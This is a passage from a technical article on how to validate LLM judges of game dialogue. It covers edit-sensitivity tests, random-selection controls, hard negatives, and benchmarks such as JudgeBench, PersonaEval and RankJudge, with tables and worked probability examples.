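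More detailed prompts made the judges more consistent across prompt versions but barely improved marginal reliability. Changing from a three-point to a five-point scale raised marginal reliability to at least 0.90 for the other three criteria, but a seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further. Discrimination breadth on Topical-Chat was between 1.7 and 3.2 for every judge and criterion, so the judges' highest- and lowest-scoring responses were further apart in θ than people's were. A judge that gives extreme scores to only a few unusual responses will also show a wide gap, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the judges separated quality better.

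The main limitation is that θ comes from the judge's own scores. If a judge overlooks the flood under all four prompts, the model assigns Mara's contradictory response a high θ, and the judge's α can also be high. On the study's text datasets, the judges' scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.2 to 0.5.

*Who can we trust?* (2026) estimates a similar parameter for each judge from pairwise comparisons, also without human labels. On a set of summaries, the parameter correlated at 0.72 with how well the judges' rankings matched human ones. It is therefore useful for deciding which judges to weight more, but it partly reflects internal consistency, which a judge with a steady bias can also have.

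### Responding to the right changes

Chen and colleagues measure discriminative power more directly by editing a text and checking whether the verdict changes when it should. They define two probabilities:

- Invariance, S, is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an irrelevant edit.
- Sensitivity, R, is the probability that it changes after a relevant edit.

Both S and R are necessary. A judge that always answers 4 has an S of 1 but an R of 0, while a judge that changes its verdict after any edit has an S of 0 but an R of 1.

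They use scientific claims rather than dialogue, and the judge has to decide whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. The relevant edits change either the scope or the strength of a claim. Scope edits make it cover more, for example by changing "some" to "all" or extending a finding to a wider population. Strength edits make it more definite, for example by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". The irrelevant edits change the formatting, formality or clause order.

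One model wrote the edits, and a model from a second family checked them. Three people then independently labelled all 478 pairs of original and edited claims without knowing which was which. They decided whether either version claimed more than the evidence supported, and agreed with each other 85% of the time on average. The team kept the 246 relevant and 96 irrelevant edits whose intended effect the majority confirmed. Judges from other model families then scored the claims.

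A judge that changes its verdict too easily would have a high R for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues therefore asked the judges for graded scores and set a cut-off for each judge that kept S at 0.90 or above. The table also shows how often each judge gave the same grade when it rescored a claim.

| Judge | Same grade on repetition | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 0.917 | 0.561 |
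| Nemotron 3 Nano | 83% | 0.906 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 100% | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 0.958 | 0.309 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68% | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 98% | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97% | 0.979 | 0.093 |
| Average | | 0.945 | 0.319 |

If a changed verdict counts as detecting a relevant edit, the average repeatability (R) of 0.945 and average sensitivity (S) of 0.319 give an AUC of (S + R) / 2, or 0.63. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least repeatable judge but also the most sensitive. Random changes cannot explain most of its lead in sensitivity, because it changed its verdict after only 8.3% of irrelevant edits. Llama 4 Scout was highly repeatable but missed more than 90% of the relevant edits.

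Scope edits changed the verdicts of all seven judges more often than strength edits did, with average rates of 38.3% and 26.2%. Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict least often, only 21% of the time. The size of the edits does not seem to explain the gap, since both types changed the length of a claim by about 5%.

The method may explain some of the missed edits, since a judge can notice a change and lower its grade without crossing the cut-off, especially if it uses only a few grades. The measured invariance is probably too high, because the human labellers disagreed about whether the two types of edit that lengthened a claim changed its meaning, and the team then dropped both types. R also counts any change of verdict as a success, even one in the wrong direction. All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may well be more sensitive.

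The figure of 0.319 therefore doesn't measure a judge's sensitivity to faults in dialogue, but a developer can use the same design to measure it. Moving "Go round by the mill" to the start of Mara's apt response should leave its score about the same. Changing one word, so that "the flood took the bridge" becomes "the flood spared the bridge", should lower the score sharply.

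## The random-selection control and what passing it proves

The random-selection control takes less work than editing responses one by one, because a developer only has to check that randomly selected responses score lower than the system's own. But "randomly selected" can mean two things, and a developer who confuses them may draw the wrong conclusion.

### Two controls with one name

One kind of random response, the mismatched response, comes from a different conversation. Mara's line about the bread and honey is an example. It would be a good answer to a guest who had asked for the bill, and its only fault is that this player asked about the north road. A judge that ignored the context would not mark it down for that, so mismatched responses test whether the judge takes the context into account at all.

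The other kind is a random candidate. The system writes several responses for the same context, and the developer picks one at random. If Mara's system wrote the apt, dull and contradictory responses, a random pick would be correct and useful a third of the time. Developers use random candidates to test a selection method, such as having a judge choose the best of several responses before the player sees one. If the chosen responses score no higher than random picks, the method has not improved the responses by the judge's measure.

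| | Mismatched response | Random candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Where it comes from | A different conversation | The same context |
| Usual quality | Unsuitable, with a few exceptions | Anything from poor to excellent |
| Likely meaning of a gap in scores | The judge reacts to the context | The selection method picks responses that the judge prefers |
| Likely meaning of no gap | The judge ignores the context | The method doesn't help, or the candidates are about equally good |

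Random candidates can be quite good. In *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), one language model wrote critical questions about arguments and another, the judge, chose among them. Random picks were useful 55.9% of the time. The judge's picks were useful 3.4 percentage points more often, a small but statistically significant gain.

A raw gain like this is hard to interpret without knowing how much better the best candidates were. A developer who has quality labels for the candidates can calculate the share of the possible gain that the judge achieves:

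recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best candidates − quality of random picks).

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports recovery of only 21.0% on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help the judge choose between responses to one prompt. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2% when the judge compared the responses directly.

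A random-candidate control is uninformative if the same judge's scores are used to both select and evaluate the responses. Suppose a judge gives each of four candidates a random number between 0 and 10 without reading them. The highest number averages 8 and a random pick averages 5, so the selected responses score three points higher on average. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by selecting responses with one model and scoring them with two others. It also calculates the random baseline exactly, by averaging the scores of all eight candidates for each prompt.

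A randomly selected candidate may be as good as the response it is compared with, so developers need mismatched responses to show that a judge can tell good responses from poor ones.

### Where the control comes from

Researchers first used mismatched responses to train automatic scorers without human ratings. Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017), in *RUBER*, trained a neural network on about 1.45 million exchanges from Douban, a Chinese forum. For each message, they gave the network the real reply and a randomly chosen one, and calculated a penalty:

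J = max(0, Δ − s(real) + s(random)),

where s is the network's score and Δ is the margin by which the real reply should win. With a margin of 0.3, scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give a penalty of 0.1, while scores of 0.8 and 0.4 give none. Once a random reply is far enough below the real one, the network has nothing more to learn from the pair.

Even this simple training produced a useful scorer. Nine volunteers rated replies from two dialogue systems, and the network's scores had Spearman correlations of 0.43 and 0.42 with their ratings. The volunteers' ratings correlated with each other at about 0.50 and 0.47 on average. Dialogue systems of the time probably often went off topic, in which case a scorer that could spot irrelevant replies would also spot many bad ones.

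Later scorers used harder examples. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) describes one, SSREM, that replaced the single random reply with several. These were chosen using information about the speakers, so that they resembled the real reply to varying degrees.

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) used random responses to check an evaluator in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*. They trained a classifier to distinguish human from machine-generated dialogue, and counted each of its errors as a success for the dialogue system. But a bad classifier also makes many errors, so they tested theirs in four situations where they knew how a perfect one would perform.

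| What the classifier must tell apart | Accuracy of a perfect classifier |
|---|---|
| Human dialogues and other human dialogues | 50% |
| Machine dialogues and other machine dialogues | 50% |
| Human dialogues and dialogues made of random utterances | 100% |
| Human dialogues and dialogues in which the next utterance replaces the response | 100% |

Their "evaluator reliability error" is the average distance from these ideal results. It ranged from 0.152 to 0.232 for the four classifiers they tried. A classifier that always guessed would have an error of (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4, or 0.25, so the worst of the four was only slightly better than guessing. One that recognized random dialogues perfectly and guessed everywhere else would have an error of 0.125, lower than any of the four. A classifier can therefore get a good average on these tests even if all it can do is spot random text.

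Li and colleagues also used random responses to check the dialogue systems. One system, which chose its words by random sampling, fooled the human-or-machine classifier 37.2% of the time, while no other system did so more than 9.8% of the time. The team then trained a classifier to distinguish each system's responses from random human ones, and it was 67.9% accurate for the sampling system and 88% to 95% accurate for the others. The sampling system's responses were sometimes incoherent or irrelevant, and its apparent success came partly from its randomness.

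Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, again used random responses for training. They built DialogRPT, a set of models that score replies, and trained one of them to distinguish real Reddit replies from random ones. On everyday dialogues, which it had not seen in training, this model picked the real response over 19 random ones 62.1% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

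### How LLM judges score mismatched responses

LLM judges give mismatched responses very low scores, at least when each response answers a single question. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had five small language models answer questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit in under 50 words. Three judges from other developers scored the answers to 1,000 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The judges also scored the same answers after they were shuffled so that each question was paired with an answer to a different one. The table shows the average scores for relevance to the question and a standardized difference calculated from the paired scores.

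| Judge | Answer to this question | Answer to another question | Standardized difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 4.36 | 1.21 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.59 | 1.21 | 3.48 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 4.07 | 1.20 | 3.21 |

The judges also scored how well each answer reflected the replies of Reddit users. The gap was smaller but still large, with averages of 2.85 to 3.20 for the original answers and 1.11 to 1.18 for the shuffled ones.

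The same judges barely distinguished the five models. For how well the answers reflected users' replies, the largest standardized difference between any two models was 0.10 to 0.16, depending on the judge. For relevance, it was 0.40 to 0.57, but models that wrote longer answers got higher scores, so this difference may be partly length bias.

It is unclear whether the judges missed real differences or the models were about equally good, because Krishnappa and colleagues had no human ratings that could settle the question. They call separation from random answers necessary but not sufficient, because it shows that a measure responds to the topic but not that it distinguishes good responses from poor ones.

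Mixing in random responses can also make judges look more consistent with each other. Krippendorff's alpha between the three judges was 0.898 for relevance, but Krishnappa and colleagues calculated it on original and shuffled answers together. Half of the answers were mismatched, and all three judges gave nearly all of those very low scores. The researchers prefer the combined figure because alpha can be misleadingly low when scores vary little. But a developer will mostly use a judge on responses that at least try to answer the player, and agreement on those alone is probably lower.

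The gap may also be smaller in dialogue. An answer to a Reddit question usually names its subject, while a conversational turn like Mara's "I wouldn't, if I were you" could fit many situations.

*Real-Time Short-Response Selection for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) compares a system with random selection, using accuracy instead of a judge's scores. The system chooses a short spoken response from a list of candidates and beats chance on every measure. The paper rightly concludes only that the system uses the dialogue context, since beating chance doesn't show that the chosen responses are good.

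### How to run the control

A developer can avoid most of the control's pitfalls by following six steps.

1. **Shuffle the system's own responses.** Move each response to a different context, as Krishnappa and colleagues did. The original and mismatched groups then contain exactly the same texts, so they have the same lengths, style and fluency.
2. **Remove accidental fits.** Exclude pairs whose contexts are the same or very similar, then have people check the rest without knowing which pairs are mismatched. The judge under test should not do this checking, because removing the random responses it likes would guarantee a pass.
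3. **Keep the prompt and settings the same.** Use the judge exactly as in the real evaluation, including the same number of calls per response.
4. **Hide the origin and shuffle the order.** The judge should not know that some responses are random. If it sees several responses at once, their order should vary.
5. **Report AUC with an interval.** Draw conversations at random with replacement, recalculate AUC, and repeat this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Drawing whole conversations matters because responses from the same conversation are not independent.
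6. **Report how many random responses pass.** Use the pass mark from the real evaluation. If 4 of 200 random responses pass, the share is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 5%.

The source of the random responses matters. In the ChatNPC test set that Adjeisah and colleagues built, for example, the median player utterance has 5 words and the median reference response has 41. If a developer took the random responses from the players' lines, a judge could pass the control by preferring longer text. If the random responses must come from another source, matching them to the reference responses for length avoids this problem.

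Accidental fits are also likely in this set because many rows share a game state. A response moved to another row at random would have the same game state about 1% of the time. Judging by the genre counts for the full dataset, it would stay within the same type of game nearly half the time. One sample response begins "Roger that, heavy support incoming", which would suit a request for help in almost any battle.

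Having the judge score relevance and overall quality separately can also help. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) does this with a GPT-5 judge that compares two responses in random order and picks one winner for quality and one for relevance. If only the relevance scores differ in a random-selection control, the judge may be detecting little besides relevance.

### The argument for the control, premise by premise

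When developers treat low scores for random responses as proof that a judge works, they rely on an argument with three premises:

1. Randomly selected responses are poor.
2. They differ from the system's responses only in quality.
3. A judge without discriminative power would not score them lower.

If all three are true, a judge that scores random responses lower must have discriminative power.

#### Are random responses poor?

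Most mismatched responses are poor, but a short reply like "I see" fits almost any conversation. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) took random responses from other conversations and avoided short ones that might fit anywhere. Annotators checked 500 of them and judged 95% irrelevant. If the other 5% were as good as the real responses, even a perfect judge would have an AUC of 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.975.

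Some judges also score generic responses too highly. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue System Metrics*, Vasselli and Watanabe replaced the real response in 100 everyday conversations with a stock phrase. The table shows how often the phrase scored at least as high as the real response. UniEval is a smaller model trained for evaluation, and the two GPT models are LLM judges.

| Stock phrase | DialogRPT | UniEval | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
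|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | 16% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| "I don't know" | 15% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| "I don't know, what do you think?" | 43% | 14% | 18% | 3% |
| "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" | 49% | 12% | 19% | 3% |

Generic phrases like these are probably a minor problem for a good LLM judge, since they rarely fooled GPT-4 and current models are much stronger. They are still a problem for the control, because asking someone to repeat a question can be a reasonable response.

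Good random responses make the control harder to pass, because they deserve to be rated highly and so narrow the score gap. If a judge passes anyway, the result is still valid, so doubts about whether random responses are poor matter mainly when a judge fails.

#### Do they differ only in quality?

Differences in style or length are more serious because they can produce a false pass. Suppose a developer compares Mara's generated responses with random lines that people wrote for other characters. The judge may give the generated responses higher scores because they are longer or resemble its own writing. It would then pass the control even if it ignored the context.

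If the control shuffles the system's own responses across contexts, a bias towards long responses raises the scores of the original and shuffled sets equally. The two sets differ only in how well each response fits its context.

But a response can fail to fit the dialogue in several ways. Mara's line about the bread and honey doesn't answer the player's question, changes the subject and leaves out the flood. A judge can score the line low after detecting only one of these faults, so the control cannot show whether the judge would detect the others.

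#### Would a judge without discriminative power fail?

The control tests only whether a judge can tell fitting responses from mismatched ones, so a judge that gave every response the same score would fail. But a developer choosing between two versions of Mara needs the judge to separate responses that both fit the conversation and differ in accuracy, usefulness or character.

A judge can have one of these abilities without the other. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that judges often gave identical scores to the preferred and rejected responses to the same prompt. Both responses in these pairs at least attempted to answer the prompt.

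The argument works only if "discriminative power" has the same narrow meaning throughout. Passing the control then proves that the judge can separate fitting responses from mismatched ones, but not that it can separate good responses from poor ones in general.

### A judge that checks only the topic

Suppose a judge scores responses only on whether they could belong to a conversation about taking the north road, giving 9 out of 10 to those that could and 2 to those that couldn't. Mara's apt, dull and contradictory responses all get 9, and the mismatched one gets 2. If we exclude randomly selected responses that happen to fit, this judge has an AUC of 1 on the control. But its AUC for separating apt responses from contradictory ones is 0.5, the same as guessing.

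A larger gap doesn't mean the judge is better either. Compare this topic-only judge with one that reads carefully and gives the apt response 9, the dull one 5, and the contradictory and mismatched ones 1 each. Suppose the system writes the apt, dull and contradictory responses equally often.

| | Topic-only judge | Careful judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the system's responses | 9 | 5 |
| Average for mismatched responses | 2 | 1 |
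| Gap | 7 | 4 |
| AUC on the control | 1 | 0.83 |
| AUC for apt against contradictory responses | 0.5 | 1 |

The careful judge looks worse on the control because it marks down the system's real mistakes. A developer who chose the judge with the largest gap would therefore pick the one that overlooks mistakes like the one about the flood.

#### A real scorer that behaves this way

The DialogRPT model trained with random replies is close to a topic-only judge. Gao and colleagues tested it and a second model, trained to predict upvotes minus downvotes, on three kinds of reply pairs. The table shows how often each model scored the first reply in the pair higher.

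| Pair of replies | Trained on random replies | Trained on upvotes |
|---|---|---|
| Real reply and random reply | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| Human reply and machine-written reply | 41.3% | 66.7% |
| Human reply with more upvotes and one with fewer | 52.2% | 68.3% |

The model trained on random replies was good at separating real replies from random ones, but barely better than guessing at predicting which human reply was more popular. It also preferred the machine-written reply in most pairs, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that those replies were relevant enough to get high scores. Neither popular replies nor human ones are always better, so the table doesn't measure quality directly. But it shows that a scorer can separate real replies from random ones and still miss differences that another model can detect.

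Measures that only count shared words pass the control too. In Krishnappa and colleagues' study, the single-word version of BLEU averaged 21% to 23% for original answers and about 17% for shuffled ones. BLEU passes even though it correlates weakly with people's ratings of dialogue.

Scorers that learn from random responses can pick up an even cruder shortcut, rewarding similarity to the previous line, because real responses often resemble that line and random ones rarely do. Vasselli and Watanabe tested a copy of the previous speaker's line as the response. UniEval scored the copy at least as high as the real response 67% of the time, GPT-3.5 did so 60% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 1% of the time.

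GPT-4's result suggests that strong LLM judges assess more than topic, so few developers today are likely to have a topic-only judge. But a judge can still miss a specific fault, just as a topic-only judge would. If it fails to account for the flood but interprets the rest of the conversation correctly, it will rate Mara's contradictory response as highly as her apt one and still reject the line about bread and honey.

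#### How much a pass should change a developer's mind

By Bayes' rule, a pass does little to distinguish a topic-only judge from a careful one. Suppose a developer thinks the judge has a 0.2 probability of being blind to context, 0.4 of checking only the topic, and 0.4 of noticing finer differences. A blind judge should pass only by luck, say 5% of the time. Either of the other two should almost always pass, say 99% of the time.

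The overall probability of a pass is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.99, or 0.802. Dividing each of the three terms by this total gives the probabilities after a pass. The same calculation with the chances of failing gives the probabilities after a failure.

| Kind of judge | Before the control | Chance of passing | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind to context | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
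| Topic-only | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Fine-grained | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

A pass almost rules out a blind judge. But topic-only and fine-grained judges pass at the same rate, so they were equally likely before the control and still are after it. The starting probabilities are only illustrative, but a pass would leave the ratio between these two unchanged whatever they were.

Using more random responses doesn't help either. A control with 10,000 of them gives a narrower interval for AUC than one with 100, but a judge that only checks whether a response is on topic passes both.

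A pass is even less informative for a strong modern judge, which a developer would hardly expect to be blind. If the judge starts with a 0.01 probability of being blind and is equally likely to be either of the other two kinds, a pass raises the probability that it is fine-grained only from 0.495 to 0.500.

To learn more, the developer needs a test on which the two kinds of judge perform differently. Suppose a topic-only judge would pass a test that uses plausible but wrong responses 10% of the time, and a fine-grained judge would pass it 80% of the time. If the judge passed this test after passing the random-selection control, the probability that it was fine-grained would rise from 0.49 to about 0.89.

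### Why a failure is more informative

In the same example, a failure raises the probability that the judge is blind from 0.20 to 0.96, because judges that read the context rarely fail. Even if the developer starts with a probability of 0.01, a failure raises it to 0.49.

This depends on first removing random responses that are generic or happen to fit the context. If they remain and cause judges that read the context to fail 30% of the time, a failure raises the probability that the judge is blind to the context from 0.20 to only 0.44. The failure is then more likely to be caused by the random responses than by the judge.

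A genuine failure means the scores don't depend enough on the context, but the judge model may not be the cause. The program may have left the conversation out of the prompt, cut it short or attached it to the wrong response. It may also have extracted the wrong number from the judge's output. The control is an easy way to catch such errors, and a developer should look for them before replacing the judge.

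A judge may also fail the control because it followed its instructions. If the developer asked it to assess only grammar, it should give Mara's mismatched response a high score, because the response is grammatically correct.

DialogRPT's upvote model shows that a scorer can fail and still be useful. It had discriminative power for popularity but almost none for relevance.

Such a scorer still needs to be combined with one that checks relevance. Gao and colleagues' three models of Reddit feedback predicted a reply's upvotes, the number of direct replies it received and the length of the discussion that followed. They also collected people's preferences on 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies. A weighted combination of the three models matched these preferences 62.9% of the time. Adding a model that scored how human-like a reply was in its context raised this to 79.2%.

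## Judges faced with plausible but worse responses

A topic-only judge passes the random-selection control but scores Mara's contradictory response as highly as her apt one. To see how common this weakness is, researchers test the same scorer on both random responses and hard negatives, which look plausible in context but are worse in a known way. If the control were a good guide to overall ability, scorers that reject random responses well would also reject hard negatives well.

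### Bad responses that borrow words from the conversation

The most direct comparisons are several years old and concern small models trained to score dialogue. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* introduced DailyDialog++, which contains 19,071 conversation excerpts with at least five good responses each. For 11,429 of them, annotators also wrote five bad responses that reuse words from the conversation or use closely related words. In one excerpt, a speaker boasts of doing 30 push-ups in a minute and a friend doubts it. One good response is "Start your timer, here we go", and one bad response is "Push up the window and look out for a minute".

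The team trained five scorers to tell good responses from random ones, then tested them on both kinds of bad response. Half of the test responses were good, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Scorer | Good or random? | Good or word-sharing? |
|---|---|---|
| BERT regressor | 73.4% | 67.6% |
| BERT+DNN | 74.7% | 60.1% |
| RUBER | 78.2% | 65.0% |
| RUBER-Large | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| DEB | 88.3% | 66.8% |

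DEB was the best at rejecting random responses but only third at rejecting word-sharing ones. It accepted about 88% of the good responses. If that rate was the same in both tests, it also accepted about 11% of the random responses and 54% of the word-sharing ones.

The Spearman correlation between the two columns is 0.2. It rises to 0.8 without the BERT regressor, the only one of the five scorers that compares the response with a reference. Five scorers are too few to show how well one test predicts the other, but a developer who chose DEB for its lead on random responses would have gained nothing on the harder ones.

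More training on random responses barely helped with word-sharing ones either. Before its final training, DEB learned from 654 million Reddit replies and an equal number of random ones. This raised its accuracy from 72.7% to 84.2% on random responses, but only from 58.1% to 59.8% on word-sharing ones.

Training on both kinds of bad response solved most of the problem, with DEB reaching 88.7% on random responses and 92.7% on word-sharing ones. Training on word-sharing responses alone could make a judge worse on random ones, even though those are the easier test. BERT+DNN trained this way reached 87.7% on word-sharing responses but fell to 60.5% on random ones.

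### Which hard negatives predict human ratings

Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a newer classifier and added a check against people. They sorted plausible but bad responses into seven kinds by fault: wrong people or things, wrong times, contradictions, lines that belong to the other speaker, failure to follow from the previous turn, an unsuitable tone or strategy, and poor language.

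They then looked for ways to produce such responses automatically. One method blanks out parts of a suitable response and has a language model fill the gaps as if the response belonged to a different conversation. For example, a guest's "I enjoyed a lot at the hotels" becomes "I enjoyed a lot at the marriage". Another has a model write a response to an unrelated conversation using keywords from the current one.

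The table shows how the choice of bad responses in training affected the classifier. Every version also trained on random ones. The last column is the Spearman correlation with human ratings of 1,500 responses, most of them written or selected by dialogue systems.

| Bad responses added in training | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, word-sharing | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 77.8% | 0.313 |
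| Good responses edited by simple rules | 88.6% | 77.2% | 0.388 |
| Responses with refilled gaps | 88.3% | 87.5% | 0.361 |
| Responses written from keywords | 89.3% | 87.0% | 0.401 |
| Word-sharing responses by people | 88.0% | 91.2% | 0.371 |

Accuracy on random responses varied by little more than one percentage point between versions, so a developer could not have used it to tell which version matched people best. Accuracy on word-sharing responses was a better guide, but still an imperfect one. The simple rules, which swapped names, pronouns and numbers or negated a sentence, did not improve accuracy on word-sharing responses, but they improved the correlation with human ratings more than the responses written by people did. Gupta and colleagues suggest that real dialogue systems often make the factual errors and contradictions that these rules produce.

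A hard negative is therefore most useful when it contains an error the system actually makes. "I play bridge on Fridays" would be a word-sharing response for Mara, but her system is far more likely to respond as if the flood had never come up than to start talking about cards.

The classifiers also gave low scores to good but indirect responses, such as "It is supposed to rain this week" in reply to a concert invitation. Mara's "Only if you can swim" is also indirect. A scorer that relies on shared content tends to accept bad responses that repeat the player's words and reject good ones that don't.

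### Tags, stock phrases, scrambled text and repetition

These classifiers learned to recognise bad responses from examples in their training data, so it is unsurprising that they struggle with unfamiliar faults. LLM judges don't depend on such examples. In *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025) tested four prompted language models alongside UniEval, the smaller trained scorer. They used 100 everyday conversations and 60 from Topical-Chat, in which the speakers draw on supplied facts.

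For each conversation, they made about 20 substitutes for the real response. Some were stock phrases or repeated lines, as in Vasselli and Watanabe's test. Others were the real response with a tag such as "teacher:" in front, or with words shuffled or deleted. The table shows how often a substitute beat the real response in the everyday conversations. Ties seem to have counted as wins for the substitute. The second column is Kendall's tau between each scorer's overall scores and people's scores.

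| Scorer | Tau with people | Tags | Stock phrases | Damaged text | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.35 | 7% | 6% | 3% | 76% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.42 | 32% | 10% | 11% | 40% |
| Mixtral | 0.51 | 32% | 6% | 10% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.51 | 11% | 4% | 6% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 27% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, probability-weighted | 0.53 | 3% | 3% | 1% | 5% |

Mixtral and GPT-3.5 matched human ratings equally well, but tags succeeded against Mixtral about three times as often as against GPT-3.5. On Topical-Chat, UniEval and GPT-3.5 also had similar correlations with human ratings (0.49 and 0.47), but repetition succeeded 4% of the time against UniEval and 40% of the time against GPT-3.5.

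Correlation with people failed to predict these differences for at least two reasons. The first is that a judge giving whole-number scores often gives the tagged response the same score as the original. Weighting the scores by their probabilities breaks most of these ties. For all four language models, weighting slightly lowered the correlation with people on the everyday conversations but reduced the average success of the substitutes. A tie between a response and its tagged copy is a fairly small error, though, so the 27% for GPT-4o looks worse than it is.

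The second reason is that people had rated the output of ordinary dialogue systems, which seldom consists of a copied line or a stray tag. A correlation with those ratings shows how a scorer handles the faults in that output, but little about how it handles others. The type of conversation matters too. UniEval's failure rate on repetition was 76% in the everyday conversations but 4% on Topical-Chat, where the responses are about three times as long. UniEval had also trained on data derived from Topical-Chat.

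GPT-4o rarely preferred a stock phrase, damaged text or a repeated line. Strong judges need subtler tests than these.

### Right and wrong answers in the same style

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue in *JudgeBench* that a judge should consider first whether a response follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, the judge should prefer "Barcelona", which is wrong but attempts an answer, to "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't. The random-selection control tests whether a judge can tell an attempted answer from an irrelevant one, but not whether it prefers the correct answer, "Madrid", to "Barcelona".

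JudgeBench tests whether LLM judges can tell correct answers from incorrect ones on difficult questions. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer questions on academic subjects, reasoning, mathematics and coding several times each. They kept the questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and paired correct answers with incorrect ones to make 350 pairs. Because the same model wrote both answers in a pair, their style gives a judge few clues about which is correct.

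Each judge sees every pair in both orders. If it picks a different answer the second time, its verdict counts as wrong, so a judge that guessed each time would be right on only a quarter of the pairs. When the benchmark appeared, many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing. The test was probably especially hard for GPT-4o because the method selects questions on which that model is unreliable.

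Judges have since improved greatly. The JudgeBench kappas in Norman and colleagues' 2026 audit correspond to accuracies ranging from roughly 64% for the weakest judge to 94% for the best.

A model that scores well on JudgeBench may not judge dialogue well. A strong model can check an exam answer by solving the problem itself, but to judge a response about whether Mara's bridge is still standing, it has to find that fact in the context and apply it, because general knowledge doesn't include it.

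### Recognizing who is speaking

To judge whether a line suits a character, a model needs some sense of how that character differs from others. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 28,565 short exchanges from novels, screenplays and educational videos. Each exchange has a line by a known speaker and a reply. The model is given written profiles of four candidates, or five for the videos, and must choose who gave the reply.

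For the novels and screenplays in PersonaEval, the wrong candidates are the characters whose profiles most resemble the right one. The judge's task is closer to telling Mara from the innkeeper across the road than to telling her from a starship pilot, as a mismatched response might require.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 68.8% of the time, and most others scored 40% to 60%. Twenty human volunteers averaged 90.8%. In one exchange, Harry Potter privately wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, then speaks, and Ron answers him by name. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro put the probability that Hermione was answering at 0.75 and Ron at 0.10, because it missed the clue in Harry's thoughts and judged the reply too measured in style for Ron.

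The gap between people and models is hard to interpret because the volunteers and the models answered different questions. The volunteers saw only exchanges that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had got wrong with high confidence. Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes the comparison conservative, but an exchange that misleads a model may be easy for people, and nobody tested the volunteers on the full set. The researchers had also discarded exchanges on which a strong model was more than 50% confident of the right speaker, so the models scored lower than they would on ordinary dialogue.

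The figures are also for models from mid-2025, and current ones are much stronger. A judge of game dialogue normally knows who is speaking, so misidentifying speakers is only indirect evidence that a model would misjudge their lines. But a model that can't tell two similar characters apart will probably fail to notice when one is given a line that suits the other.

### One flaw in one turn

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that is closer to what a dialogue judge does. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same document, such as a research paper or a company's annual report. One of the conversations has a single flaw in one turn. The judge gets credit only if it correctly identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. For five-turn conversations, a random guess has a 1 in 70 chance of being right.

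There are seven types of flaw:

- contradicting an earlier turn
- evading the question
- burying the answer in a muddle
- inventing an answer that the document doesn't contain
- forgetting an earlier instruction
- guessing what an ambiguous question means instead of asking
- refusing a question that the document answers

Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the two conversations separately and made sure that both created an opportunity for the flaw. If the flaw is an invented answer, for example, the user in the better conversation also asks something the document doesn't cover, and the assistant admits that it doesn't know. They didn't edit one turn of a finished conversation, as Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims, because a judge comparing the two versions could look for the difference.

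GPT-5.5 also checked the results, and 821 of 1,200 pairs passed. The researchers dropped 118 pairs that all 21 judges got right or all got wrong. They then inspected 120 of the remaining 703 and found 17 with a wrong or ambiguous label. They removed these and the hardest 5% of the rest, where bad labels were most common. This left 652 pairs, but it probably also removed some of the hardest genuine flaws.

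#### Easy flaws hide differences between judges

The results are ratings like those in chess, with each judgment treated as a match between a judge and a pair. A judge with rating J solves a pair with difficulty Q with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − J)/400)).

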